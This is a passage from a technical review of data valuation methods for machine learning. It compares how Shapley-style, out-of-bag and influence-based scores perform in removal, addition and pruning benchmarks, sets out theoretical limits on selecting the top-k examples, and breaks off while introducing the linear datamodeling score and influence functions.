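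A method can therefore beat random values at removal just by keeping wrong labels out of its top 200. To show that a method finds especially helpful examples, experimenters would have to find that removing its top 200 lowers accuracy more than removing 200 correctly labelled examples at random. This baseline would be easy to add because the experimenters know which labels they changed, but Jiang and colleagues compare the methods only with fully random values.

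### The 2023 results

Jiang and colleagues summarise their results by rating each method against the random baseline:

| Method | Detecting wrong labels | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | Much better | Similar or worse | Much better |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN Shapley | Better | Much better | Much better |
| DVRL | Better | Better | Much better |
| AME | Similar or worse | Much better | Better |
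| Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, "InfluenceFunction", LAVA | Similar or worse | Better | Better |
| Volume-based Shapley | Similar or worse | Similar or worse | Similar or worse |

The five methods rated "much better" at addition are the same five that beat the random baseline at detecting wrong labels, as one would expect if the two tasks measure nearly the same ability. Data-OOB had the lowest addition accuracy of all the methods on every tabular dataset.

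Four other methods that failed at detection still did somewhat better than random at addition, as did AME. This may be because addition uses only the order of the values, so a bad k-means split cannot affect the result.

In the removal tests, AME and the three Shapley methods that use labels did best. On the "fried" dataset, removing the 20% of examples they valued most lowered test accuracy to 75% or less. Data Banzhaf and "InfluenceFunction" also did well, DVRL varied greatly between datasets, and leave-one-out was only slightly better than random. Data-OOB often did worse than random: removing its highest-valued examples hurt the model less than removing examples at random. (The main text says that every method except Data-OOB beat the random baseline, but the ratings also count Volume-based Shapley as a failure.) Results on text and images were similar, with KNN Shapley especially strong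 at removal.

Data-OOB's failure is stronger evidence than its success. Its top 200 examples probably include very few wrong labels, so removing them raises the share of wrong labels in the remaining data. That alone should have made Data-OOB beat random values. It often did worse, which suggests that it ranks the most dispensable correct examples highest, namely ordinary ones with many similar examples.

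AME shows the opposite pattern, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that it finds beneficial examples but not faulty ones. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The F1 score depends on the group with the lower values, while removal depends on the top of the ranking. AME could therefore keep wrong labels out of its top 200 and still fail to separate them from the many examples it values at zero. Removing random correctly labeled examples as a baseline would show how much of AME's success in the removal test comes from keeping wrong labels out of the top 200.

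### Later runs

Wibiral and colleagues extended both tasks in their comparison. They removed up to half of the training examples, highest-valued first, and added up to half, lowest-valued first, in steps of 5%. Together, the two tasks test the whole ranking. The table gives the average accuracy on the six tabular datasets with 20% wrong labels.

| Method | Removal, 0–50% | Addition, 5–50% |
|---|---|---|
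| KNN Shapley | 67.2% | 61.0% |
| LossVal, 5 epochs | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| LossVal, 30 epochs | 69.9% | 65.3% |
| DVRL | 70.4% | 61.3% |
| Data-OOB | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| LAVA | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Beta Shapley | 73.1% | 64.0% |
| Data Shapley | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| Data Banzhaf | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| "InfluenceFunction" (subsampling) | 74.7% | 64.9% |
| AME | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 74.9% | 65.0% |

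The published table has no random baseline, but AME and leave-one-out can stand in for one because they ranked wrong labels no better than chance in the same study. KNN Shapley, the best method in both tasks, lowers accuracy by almost 8 points more than they do in the removal task and 4 points more in the addition task.

Two results from 2023 are reversed. AME, one of the best methods at removal in the original comparison, is now level with the weakest, while Data-OOB is clearly better than the chance-level methods. Two possible causes are the switch from logistic regression to a neural network as the base model and the longer removal. With a perfect detector, the share of wrong labels would reach 40% when half of the examples are removed, so detection matters much more than in the original task.

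LossVal's addition result is hard to explain. LossVal was the best method at detecting wrong labels, yet its addition accuracy is the highest of any method. With a perfect detector, more than half the labels would be wrong in seven of the ten training sets, which should bring the average accuracy well below 50%. Even an imperfect detector should do better than chance. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the retrained model was a logistic regression or a neural network. The addition figures are therefore weak evidence about LossVal.

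On the six regression datasets, DVRL did best in both tasks. AME, Data Banzhaf, Data-OOB, leave-one-out and the subsampling method had identical scores, as they did when detecting errors, so those results probably reflect the same fault in the set-up.

Wibiral and colleagues also tested whether data values can guide the collection of new data. They used 1,276 car crash tests, which are very expensive to run. After valuing the training examples, they trained a second model to predict those values from facts known before a crash, such as the car's mass and body type. They then added the 1% of unused crash tests with the highest predicted values, about five tests, and retrained. The mean squared error was 0.234 without new data, 0.237 with randomly chosen tests, and between 0.231 and 0.246 with the valuation methods. The standard errors were 0.007 to 0.010, so no method clearly helped. Wibiral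 and colleagues write that LossVal performed best, but its errors were 0.242 and 0.244, slightly higher than without new data.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation by Leveraging Global and Local Statistical Information*, introduced GLOC, a modified version of AME. AME's LASSO regression assumes that most examples have a value of zero. Zhou and colleagues examined estimated values on simulated data and CIFAR-10 and found that they followed a bell curve more closely. GLOC therefore uses a penalty that shrinks all values without setting most of them to zero, and adds a term for neighbouring examples:

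$$\min_{\beta}\;\lVert U-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}S_{ij}(\beta_i-\beta_j)^2$$

As in AME, $U$ lists the subsets' utilities, $X$ records which examples each subset contained, and $\beta_i$ is the value of example $i$. $N(i)$ contains the five nearest neighbours of example $i$. The weight $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$, negated if their labels differ. The last term pulls the values of similar examples together if they share a label and pushes them apart if they do not.

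Zhou and colleagues followed OpenDataVal's protocol for removing and adding examples and plotted the results for four datasets. Removing examples in GLOC's order gave the lowest accuracy. Adding them in GLOC's order gave the lowest accuracy at first, then the highest as the better examples entered. DVRL did well at removal on electricity and MiniBooNE but poorly on the other two datasets.

GLOC's lead over AME at addition probably comes from the neighbour term. A mislabelled example tends to have neighbours with a different label, so the term separates its value from theirs. GLOC is also much better than AME at detecting wrong labels (an F1 score of 0.47 against 0.09 on the "pol" dataset at 10% noise). GLOC's success at removal is more interesting, but it has the same two possible explanations as AME's because there is no baseline that removes random correct examples.

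Zhou and colleagues also report that GLOC's values are closer to the true Shapley values than AME's, with a mean squared error 6 to 206 times smaller depending on the dataset. But they estimated these "true" values with a regression on as many trained models as there are training examples. A regression with 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 noisy measurements has barely enough data to determine the values, so this comparison deserves little weight.

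*KAIROS* reports a larger removal test, on 10,000 IMDB reviews and 3,700 STL-10 photographs, with 20% of labels wrong and five repetitions. When the highest-valued examples were removed first, accuracy fell more with KAIROS than with LAVA, Data-OOB, DVRL or KNN Shapley on both datasets. *KAIROS* concludes that most of the other methods identify only low-valued data. The KAIROS method gives higher values to inputs that are common in the validation set but rare in the training set. Such examples have few substitutes, which may be why removing them lowers accuracy.

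Zhang and colleagues used only nearest-neighbour classifiers in their removal test. An influence-function baseline did poorly, and LAVA was inconsistent. The leave-one-out curve flattened early, which they attribute to the simplicity of leave-one-out.

### Pruning low-valued examples

A third kind of test, called pruning, removes the lowest-valued examples first. The aim is to keep accuracy as high as possible, or even raise it, with less data, so a higher curve is better. The $S$ examples that remain are $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_S$, the top of the ranking. Pruning covers the case that OpenDataVal's two tasks leave out.

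Label noise affects this test too. If 200 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, a perfect detector reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 11% after 100 removals and to zero after 200. Up to that point, pruning mainly tests the detection of wrong labels again. Only further removals test whether a method can identify correctly labeled examples that the model doesn't need.

In *KAIROS*, pruning with KAIROS, Data-OOB or KNN Shapley raised accuracy on STL-10 by similar amounts, while pruning with DVRL or LAVA did not raise it. On IMDB, every method except DVRL could remove 30% of the examples without losing accuracy. This result is weak by itself, because 7,000 randomly chosen reviews may train a model almost as well as 10,000.

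Different studies use the same names for different tests. *OpenDataVal* adds the lowest-valued examples to an empty set and treats low accuracy as the sign of a good method. *Eigen-Value* (2025), which introduces a way to value data for use in a new domain, adds the highest-valued examples to an existing set of 1,000 and treats high accuracy as the sign of a good method. Its removal test takes out the top 50% at once instead of step by step. It also measures accuracy in a different domain from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. A method's "addition" result in one study may therefore be no guide to its "addition" result in another.

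In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) point out that the direction of removal affects how methods rank. Ghorbani and Zou showed pruning curves when they introduced Data Shapley, while OpenDataVal emphasises removing high values. Brajovic and colleagues know of no formal discussion of the difference. In their reading of the literature, out-of-bag methods tend to do best when low values are removed first, and Shapley methods when high values are removed first. Reporting only one direction can therefore make either family look better.

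They also found that a result can reverse depending on how many examples they removed. Removing the examples with the highest Data-OOB values first made accuracy rise and then collapse, while removing them last gave a final accuracy among the best. Typical examples seem dispensable while there are plenty of them, but essential when little else remains. This may also explain why Data-OOB did badly in OpenDataVal's removal task, which stops at 20%, and well in the version by Wibiral and colleagues, which continues to 50%.

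### Constrained data-value maximisation

Brajovic and colleagues use a small artificial dataset to show why pruning by Shapley value can fail. Its eight training examples form four clusters of three, two, two and one. The model classifies a cluster's test examples correctly as long as at least one training example from that cluster remains. If each cluster accounts for 25 points of accuracy, its members share those points equally, so their Shapley values are 8.3 each in the cluster of three, 12.5 each in the pairs, and 25 for the single example.

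Pruning this set to four examples by Shapley value removes the entire cluster of three and then one member of a pair, which leaves three clusters and 75% accuracy. Keeping one example from each cluster would have preserved 100%. Banzhaf values give the same order. If the test examples are instead distributed across clusters in the same proportions as the training examples, every Shapley value is 12.5 points and the ranking is arbitrary.

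An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that real data can behave similarly. Brajovic and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values twice, using 1,000 models and 10,000 models. Both sets of values beat random pruning until about half of the data was removed. After that, the 10,000-model values did far worse than random pruning, while the 1,000-model values stayed slightly better than random. Since the more accurate estimates did worse, the problem seems to come from using Banzhaf values for deep pruning rather than from estimation error.

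Their alternative, constrained data-value maximisation (CDVM), chooses a set of examples instead of ranking them one by one. It starts from a table of attribution scores $T_{ij}$, each estimating how much training example $i$ helps the model classify validation example $j$ correctly. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the method keeps example $i$ and 0 if not, and let $v_j=\sum_i T_{ij}w_i$ be the total support for validation example $j$. To keep $S$ examples, the method solves

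$$\max_{w}\;\alpha\sum_j v_j-(1-\alpha)\sum_j\max(v_j-\kappa,\,0)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i w_i=S$$

The second sum penalises support above a limit $\kappa$. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the expression is half the sum of $\min(v_j,\kappa)$, so once a validation example has support $\kappa$, further support adds nothing. If $\kappa$ equals the support from one example, the best choice of four examples in the dataset with four clusters is one from each cluster.

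Brajovic and colleagues estimate the table by training 5,000 models, each on a random 3% of the training set, and applying Data Banzhaf's estimator to each validation example separately. They let each $w_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier to solve, and then keep the $S$ examples with the largest weights.

They tested the method on six datasets from OpenDataVal, with 1,000 training examples each and 25 repetitions, keeping between 5% and 30% of the data. They appear not to have planted wrong labels, so the results cannot be due to detecting them. The comparison included a method by Yang and colleagues that uses influence functions to find examples whose removal barely changes the model's parameters. They reported this method's best accuracy from any of its settings, so its results are an upper bound. The table shows accuracy with 100 examples left.

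| Dataset | CDVM | Data-OOB | Data Banzhaf | Influence functions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nomao | 0.830 | 0.791 | 0.710 | 0.858 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.525 | 0.413 | 0.438 | 0.530 | 0.420 |
| pol | 0.757 | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.472 | 0.710 |
| IMDB | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| adult | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.648 | 0.673 |
| BBC | 0.941 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.938 | 0.901 |

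CDVM had the highest accuracy in 24 of the 36 combinations of dataset and size. Counting other versions of CDVM raises this to 28, and all four extra wins came from doubling the number of models to 10,000. Many margins are small. With 30% of "adult" left, for instance, CDVM reached 0.735 and random pruning 0.734.

Data Banzhaf did worse than random pruning in 24 of the 36 cases, while CDVM did better than random in 33. Without its limit on support, CDVM is Data Banzhaf computed from the same table, so the gain comes from spreading the support over different validation examples, not from better attribution scores. Data-OOB beat random in 22 cases, including all those on the two text datasets, but at no size of nomao and almost no size of CIFAR-10.

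On the nomao dataset, CDVM with its standard settings was no better than random at 20 to 30%, and Brajovic and colleagues had to adjust the settings by hand to improve it. They think the cause is the large number of scores close to zero in that dataset's table.

The best set also depends on how many examples it may contain. In one test, sets chosen for 5, 10 and 15% of the data each reached their highest accuracy at the intended size, and accuracy fell steeply at smaller and larger sizes. Larger sets mostly contained the smaller ones, but on average only 0.2% of the training examples were in the chosen set in most repetitions at all six sizes. Data values give a single ranking of the examples, so they cannot identify the best set at every size.

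### Removing one group at a time

In all these tests, each training set depends on every earlier removal or addition, so the effect of any one part of the ranking is hard to isolate. *PAD* (2026), a valuation method for autonomous driving, uses a simpler design. It sorts a collection of synthetic driving demonstrations by value, divides them into five equal groups, and retrains a driving model five times, leaving out a different group each time. This tests the middle of the ranking in the same way as the ends.

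With all the demonstrations, the model had a driving score of 84.31. Removing the lowest-valued group raised the score by 0.70, and removing the second-lowest raised it by 1.41. Removing any of the other three groups lowered it, and removing the highest-valued group caused the largest loss, 1.30. The rank correlation between a group's value and the effect of removing it was −0.900, rather than a perfect −1, because the two lowest-valued groups were out of order.

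*PAD* reports a p-value of 0.037 for this correlation, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable for five groups. Of the 120 possible orders, 10 have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, so the exact p-value is 0.083. The result supports the claim that the method separates harmful from helpful groups of demonstrations, but five groups are too few to establish it firmly. The test also does not show whether the values rank demonstrations correctly within a group.

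## Why the highest-valued examples need not form the best training set

Pruning by data value keeps the $k$ highest-valued examples. These have the largest sum of values, $\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)$, of any set $S$ of $k$ examples. The procedure therefore assumes that a larger sum means a higher utility, which the definition of a data value does not guarantee.

In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values are the coefficients of a linear approximation to the utility, $\hat U(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)$. They measured how well this approximation predicts the accuracy of models trained on random subsets. The mean squared error was 2.40 for Data Shapley, 0.128 for Data Banzhaf and 0.089 for an ordinary linear regression. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would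 give an error of at most 0.25. Data Shapley's error is well above that, partly because of the scale of its values. Doubling every value would change the predictions without changing which examples are in the top $k$, so the order needs a separate test.

### A better pair with a smaller sum

The earlier training set contains two identical examples, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which together raise the utility from 0.5 to 0.8. If we replace the mislabelled example with $d$, a correct example of another kind that adds 0.1 whatever else is present, the exact Shapley values are 0.15 for each copy and 0.10 for $d$.

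| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| $a_1$ and $d$ (or $a_2$ and $d$) | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The top two examples are the copies, which make the worse pair because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Ranking by leave-one-out gives the better pair in this case, because the copies score 0 and $d$ scores 0.1. But if only one example is selected, the same ranking gives $d$, with a utility of 0.6, when either copy would give 0.8.

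### What the Shapley values leave out

Studies disagree about whether Data Shapley selects better than chance. To explain why, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, asked whether someone who knows only the Shapley values can tell which of two sets, $S_1$ and $S_2$, has the higher utility. They treat this as a hypothesis test. A test $h$ takes the list of Shapley values and returns the probability of declaring $S_2$ better. Its quality depends on two worst cases:

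$$\text{TrueNeg}(h)=\inf_{U:\,U(S_1)\ge U(S_2)}\big[1-h(\phi(U))\big],\qquad \text{TruePos}(h)=\inf_{U:\,U(S_1)<U(S_2)}h(\phi(U))$$

A perfect test would score 1 on both, and a coin flip scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the two scores never add up to more than 1, for any two different sets other than the empty set and the full one. So without some restriction on the utility, no use of the Shapley values can guarantee better results than a coin flip.

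In their example, three clients supply training data, and the validation set has equal parts from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B, and client 3 has data from C.

| Clients included | Utility, separate sources | Utility, overlapping sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
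| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 whether the sources are separate or overlapping. All pairs are equally good when the sources are separate, but clients 1 and 2 are the worst pair when the sources overlap.

The two columns differ by 1/3 wherever exactly one of clients 1 and 2 is present, and agree everywhere else. The general proof uses the same kind of change, adding a fixed amount to the utility of every set that contains exactly one member of $T$, where $T$ is any group of two or more examples. This leaves all the Shapley values the same but can make either of two given sets the better one. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

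The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that Data Shapley usually selects no better than chance. It considers worst cases over every possible function, and its proof lets the added amounts grow without limit, while a real accuracy can't exceed 1.

### Utilities for which the top examples are best

Wang and colleagues also identify a class of utilities for which the top $k$ Shapley values always give a best set of size $k$, whatever $k$ is. These are the monotonically transformed modular functions:

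$$U(S)=f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big)$$

Each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and $f$ is any increasing function. Since $f$ never reverses an order, the $k$ examples with the largest weights form a best set. If $w_i\ge w_j$, adding $i$ to any set is at least as good as adding $j$. The difference between their Shapley values is a positively weighted average of the differences between these two choices, so the Shapley values follow the order of the $w_i$.

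The set with two copies is outside this class. $a_1$ alone gives 0.8 and $d$ alone gives 0.6, so $a_1$ would need the larger weight. But with $a_2$ already in the set, adding $d$ gives 0.9 and adding $a_1$ gives 0.8, so $d$ would need the larger weight.

The class includes the correctness of a kernel classifier on a single validation example. In such a classifier, every training example votes for its own label, with more weight the closer it is to the validation example, and the prediction is correct if the right label receives the most weight. Accuracy on a whole validation set averages many such functions, each with different vote weights, and this average generally falls outside the class.

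A second result covers training sets that mix clean and bad examples. If a set has $k$ clean examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility, then the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values form a best set of that size. The guarantee applies only to that size, so with 800 clean examples out of 1,000, it doesn't help in choosing the best 200. The result also means that OpenDataVal's removal and addition tasks, where 20% of the labels are wrong, favour Data Shapley, and its success there may not carry over to clean data.

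### Predicting when selection will work

For other utilities, Wang and colleagues propose fitting the closest function of the form above and measuring the error with the normalised residual, which is the mean squared error of the fit divided by the variance of the utility. The models trained to estimate the Shapley values can also supply the data for the fit. A low residual suggests that Data Shapley will select well, but a high one is inconclusive, because Data Shapley may also select well for utilities that don't have this form.

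They also give an upper bound on the smallest achievable residual. The bound uses a random subset $S$ and a second subset $S'$, made from $S$ by switching each example in or out with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. If $c$ is the correlation between $U(S)$ and $U(S')$, the residual is at most $(1-c)/(1-\rho^2)$. If switching 10% of the examples ($\rho=0.8$) leaves a correlation of 0.9, the best fit misses at most 0.1/0.36, or 28%, of the variance. So a utility that changes little when the data changes a little is close to the favourable class.

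The main experiments used logistic regression, with 40,000 trained models to estimate each set of Shapley values. For every selection size, Wang and colleagues also drew 50,000 random sets and recorded their average and highest accuracy. On clean data, Data Shapley was slightly better or worse than the random average, and far below the best random set. With many flipped labels it matched or beat the best random set. (The best of 50,000 sets owes part of its lead to luck, because the same validation examples served to compute the values and to judge the selection.)

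To test the heuristic, Wang and colleagues made 200 versions of each dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped, and selected 10, 30, 50 and 70% of the examples. Selection was clearly better at lower residuals, and results varied widely at high ones. But the versions of a dataset differ mainly in their noise rate, so the residual may only reflect how many labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues trust the heuristic only for comparing versions of similar data, not datasets from different fields.

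### NASH: one total for each validation example

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply that learning algorithms don't produce arbitrary utilities, so the coin-flip result need not apply to them. They call a utility Shapley-informative at a given size if some function of a set's summed values predicts its utility to within $\epsilon$ for all but a share $\delta$ of random sets of that size. Validation accuracy fails this test in their experiments, since sets with the same sum had a wide range of accuracies. Correctness on a single validation example passes, assuming that no training example corrects the model's answer when added to some sets and spoils it when added to others. The answer is then probably right once the summed values pass a threshold. In one worked case with 400 of 2,000 examples selected, the threshold mispredicts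 correctness for at most 0.36% of sets.

Tian and colleagues tested the assumption on a tabular dataset by sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for every pair of one training and one validation example. The median training example violated the assumption in 0.025% of cases and the worst in 0.16%. These low rates are weaker evidence for the assumption than they seem, because adding one training example probably leaves most answers unchanged, and an unchanged answer can't count as a violation.

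Their method, NASH, keeps a separate total for each validation example. Write $\phi_v(i)$ for the Shapley value of training example $i$ when the utility is correctness on validation example $v$. NASH looks for the set of size $k$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v}-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in S}\phi_v(i)\Big)$$

The curve flattens as the total for a validation example grows, so further support for an already secure answer adds little to the objective. If the curve were a straight line, the method would reduce to choosing the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values. NASH builds the set greedily, at each step adding the example that raises the objective most.

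Suppose the example with two copies has ten validation examples. The model gets five right without any data, either copy corrects three more, and $d$ corrects one other. Each copy then has a value of 0.5 for each of the three validation examples it corrects, and $d$ has a value of 1 for the one it corrects. With $\lambda=2$, adding $a_1$ first raises the objective by $3(1-e^{-1})=1.90$, compared with 0.86 for $d$. Adding $a_2$ next would raise it by only $3(e^{-1}-e^{-2})=0.70$, while $d$ would still add 0.86, so NASH selects the better pair, $a_1$ and $d$. With $\lambda=1$, $a_2$ would add 0.72 at the second step and $d$ only 0.63, so NASH mistakenly selects both copies, as Data Shapley does. NASH selects the better pair when $\lambda$ is above $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. Tian and colleagues report that the choice of $\lambda$ made little difference in their tests.

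They compared NASH with random selection and Data Shapley on three tabular datasets using logistic regression, and with further methods when fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. NASH had the highest validation accuracy at every selection size. Data Shapley improved as they introduced more wrong labels, but NASH stayed ahead. Once the values were computed, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds. NASH is designed to raise validation accuracy, which is the reported measure, so its lead on new inputs could be smaller. The constrained method of Brajovic and colleagues is similar, but it sets a hard limit on the support for each validation example instead of using a curve.

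### Failure with every utility known

Another natural restriction on the utility is diminishing returns. A utility is *monotone* if adding examples never lowers it, and *submodular* if an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

$$U(A\cup\{i\})-U(A)\;\ge\;U(B\cup\{i\})-U(B)\qquad\text{for all }A\subseteq B,\ i\notin B$$

When both conditions hold and the empty set has utility 0, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection, which measures the gain afresh after every choice, reaches at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible utility. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a workshop paper, proves that top-$k$ selection has no such guarantee, even when the utility of every subset is known exactly. For any $k\ge2$, any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and any $M>0$, there is a learning problem with a monotone, submodular utility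 where

- the best set of $k$ examples has a utility of at least $k(1-\varepsilon)M$;
- the top $k$ by Shapley value have a utility of exactly $M$;
- the top $k$ by leave-one-out value have an average utility of at most $3M/k$.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and groups of duplicates. With $k=10$, $M=0.09$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, there are eleven groups of ten copies. Any member of the first group lets the classifier label 9% of the test inputs correctly, and any member of another group adds that group's own separate 8.91%. Ten copies share each gain, so the Shapley values are 0.009 in the first group and 0.00891 in the others. The ten highest-valued examples are therefore the whole first group, with a utility of 0.09. One example from each of ten groups, including the first, would give a utility of 0.09 + 9 × 0.0891 = 0.892.

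Leave-one-out gives every example a score of zero, so selecting by these scores amounts to choosing at random, which performs poorly if most examples belong to groups with little effect. The paper also constructs cases where drawing examples with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values reaches at most $3/k$ of the best utility.

A guarantee is again possible if every example still adds some utility when it joins after all the others. The *curvature* $\kappa$ is the largest share of its stand-alone gain that any example loses by joining last instead of first. The workshop paper proves that the $k$ examples with the highest leave-one-out scores reach at least $1-e^{-(1-\kappa)}$ of the best utility, which is 39% when $\kappa=0.5$. For Shapley values, Chi and colleagues prove a bound of $(1-\kappa)^2$, or 25% in the same case. But a single example that adds nothing once its copies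 are included makes $\kappa=1$, and both bounds are then zero. Large datasets usually contain such examples, so the bounds are more useful for explaining failures than for guaranteeing good results.

Learning doesn't always have diminishing returns, either. Suppose a classifier must find a threshold on a line, and its training examples all lie on one side of it. The classifier gives the same answer everywhere, and more examples from that side don't help. The first example from the other side creates a boundary and raises accuracy sharply. In tests with logistic regression and a small image network, the measured violations of diminishing returns shrank as the pool of data grew. The paper also constructs problems in which a group of examples becomes useful only after an unknown number of them have been selected. In these problems, even greedy selection can't guarantee a fixed share of the best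 utility.

### Score, estimate or sum

A selection result can therefore be poor because the score measures the wrong thing, because the estimate of the score is noisy, or because accurate scores for individual examples don't add up to the value of the set. A benchmark that only retrains on the top $k$ examples can't show which of these is the cause.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* uses exact KNN Shapley values, which removes estimation error, and also combines the same values in a way other than addition to test the effect of adding them. It selects as many images as there are classes and trains a linear classifier on fixed features from a large image network.

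| Method of selection | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Classes covered, of 10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Classes covered, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.541 | 6.3 | 0.265 | 64.0 |
| Highest KNN Shapley values | 0.433 | 5.3 | 0.245 | 60.3 |
| Highest KNN Shapley values within each class | 0.682 | 10 | 0.363 | 100 |
| Greedy coverage, without values | 0.779 | 9.0 | 0.391 | 76.7 |

The second and third rows use the same values, so the large gain comes entirely from requiring an equal number of images per class. Selecting only ten images makes this a severe test, because ten random images from ten equally common classes cover only $10(1-0.9^{10})=6.5$ classes on average. The gap shrinks as more images are selected.

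The same paper makes a cleaner comparison using a score for how much an example should reduce uncertainty about the predictions of interest. On CIFAR-100, recomputing the score after choosing each example gave an accuracy of 0.411. Computing it once and taking the highest-scoring examples gave 0.216, below the 0.280 from random selection.

The score still matters. In one test, 30% of the CIFAR-100 pool consisted of outliers with random labels. Greedy coverage filled 97% of its selection with these outliers, and accuracy fell to 0.011. Selecting for coverage from only the more typical half of the pool gave an accuracy of 0.387. Tian and colleagues likewise found that leave-one-out values remained weaker than Shapley and Banzhaf values when NASH combined them.

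A single score per example can still identify a good training set, because a method that has found such a set by any means can give its members high scores and everything else low ones. Chi and colleagues similarly define an ideal set of values, in which each value records when an example enters the best possible order of selection. Finding that order exactly takes exponential time. Where they could compute it, the best of nine methods, mostly in OpenDataVal's implementations, fell short of it by 8.4 to 23.8% in average accuracy across eight datasets. Random selection was the best of the nine on one of these datasets, "fried".

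Deng and colleagues left data selection out of the *dattri* benchmark because a recent study had shown the task to be "problematic", and kept wrong-label detection as their only practical task. Leaving selection out avoids marking a score down for a bad way of combining its values, but it also means the benchmark cannot test whether the scores help people choose data. The benchmark still partly assumes additivity, because it keeps the linear datamodeling score, which also sums attribution scores, though over random subsets instead of the highest-scoring examples.

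## Predicting what a retrained model would do

The most direct test of attribution scores is to use them to predict how a model's output would change if its training data changed, then retrain the model on the changed data and compare the prediction with the result. The output can be any number the model produces for one test example, such as its loss or its log-odds for the right label (the logarithm of that label's probability divided by the combined probability of the other labels). The test needs no planted faults, so it isn't limited to the kinds of influence that experimenters know how to plant.

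### Leaving out one example, or half of them

Write $f(S)$ for the output after training on a subset $S$, and $\tau_i$ for the attribution score of training example $i$. The leave-one-out correlation compares the scores with the actual effects of single removals from the full training set $D$:

$$\operatorname{corr}_i\big(\tau_i,\;f(D)-f(D\setminus\{i\})\big)$$

Computing the correlation across the training examples requires a retrained model for each example, and many more when training is random.

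Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as an alternative that changes much more of the data at once. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f(S_j)$ for one test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the subset's members, $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
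4. Rank the subsets by $f$ and by $g$, and compute the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other test examples, using the same trained models, and average the results.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and an experimenter draws four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-odds after retraining | Actual rank |
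|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the LDS is $1-6\times2/(4\times15)=0.8$. Random scores would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do. Park and colleagues recommend using 100 to 500 trained models and averaging the LDS over enough test examples.

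Because all the subsets have the same size, adding 1 to every score in the example would add 2 to every sum and leave the ranks unchanged. D's score would change from −0.2 to 0.8, but the LDS would stay the same. Even a perfect LDS therefore shows only that the scores are right relative to one another. Neither the LDS nor the leave-one-out correlation can show whether an example is helpful or harmful.

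Larger changes to the data are easier to detect. If the effects of 5,000 training examples add up and have a standard deviation of $s$, the output of models trained on random halves of the set has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{5000}/2$, or $35s$.

The size of the subsets also determines which dependence the test measures. For example, either of the two identical examples $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the beginning is enough to raise the utility by 0.3. If each subset omits 1% of the training set, both copies are missing from about one subset in 10,000, so the best score for each is close to its leave-one-out value of 0. If each subset omits half, both are missing from about one in four, and the best score for each is about 0.15. Deng and colleagues train on random halves, while EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, leaves out a random 1% for each of the 100 retrained language models in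 *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*.

The obvious way to get a high LDS is to fit the scores to retrained models. A linear datamodel does this with the same kind of regression as AME, but predicts one output instead of accuracy. Park and colleagues call it an "oracle" of sorts, because its predictions are good but may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. Other methods try to predict nearly as well with far less training.

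### Methods based on gradients

Up to sign and scale, the influence function that Koh and Liang brought to machine learning is

$$\tau_i=\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

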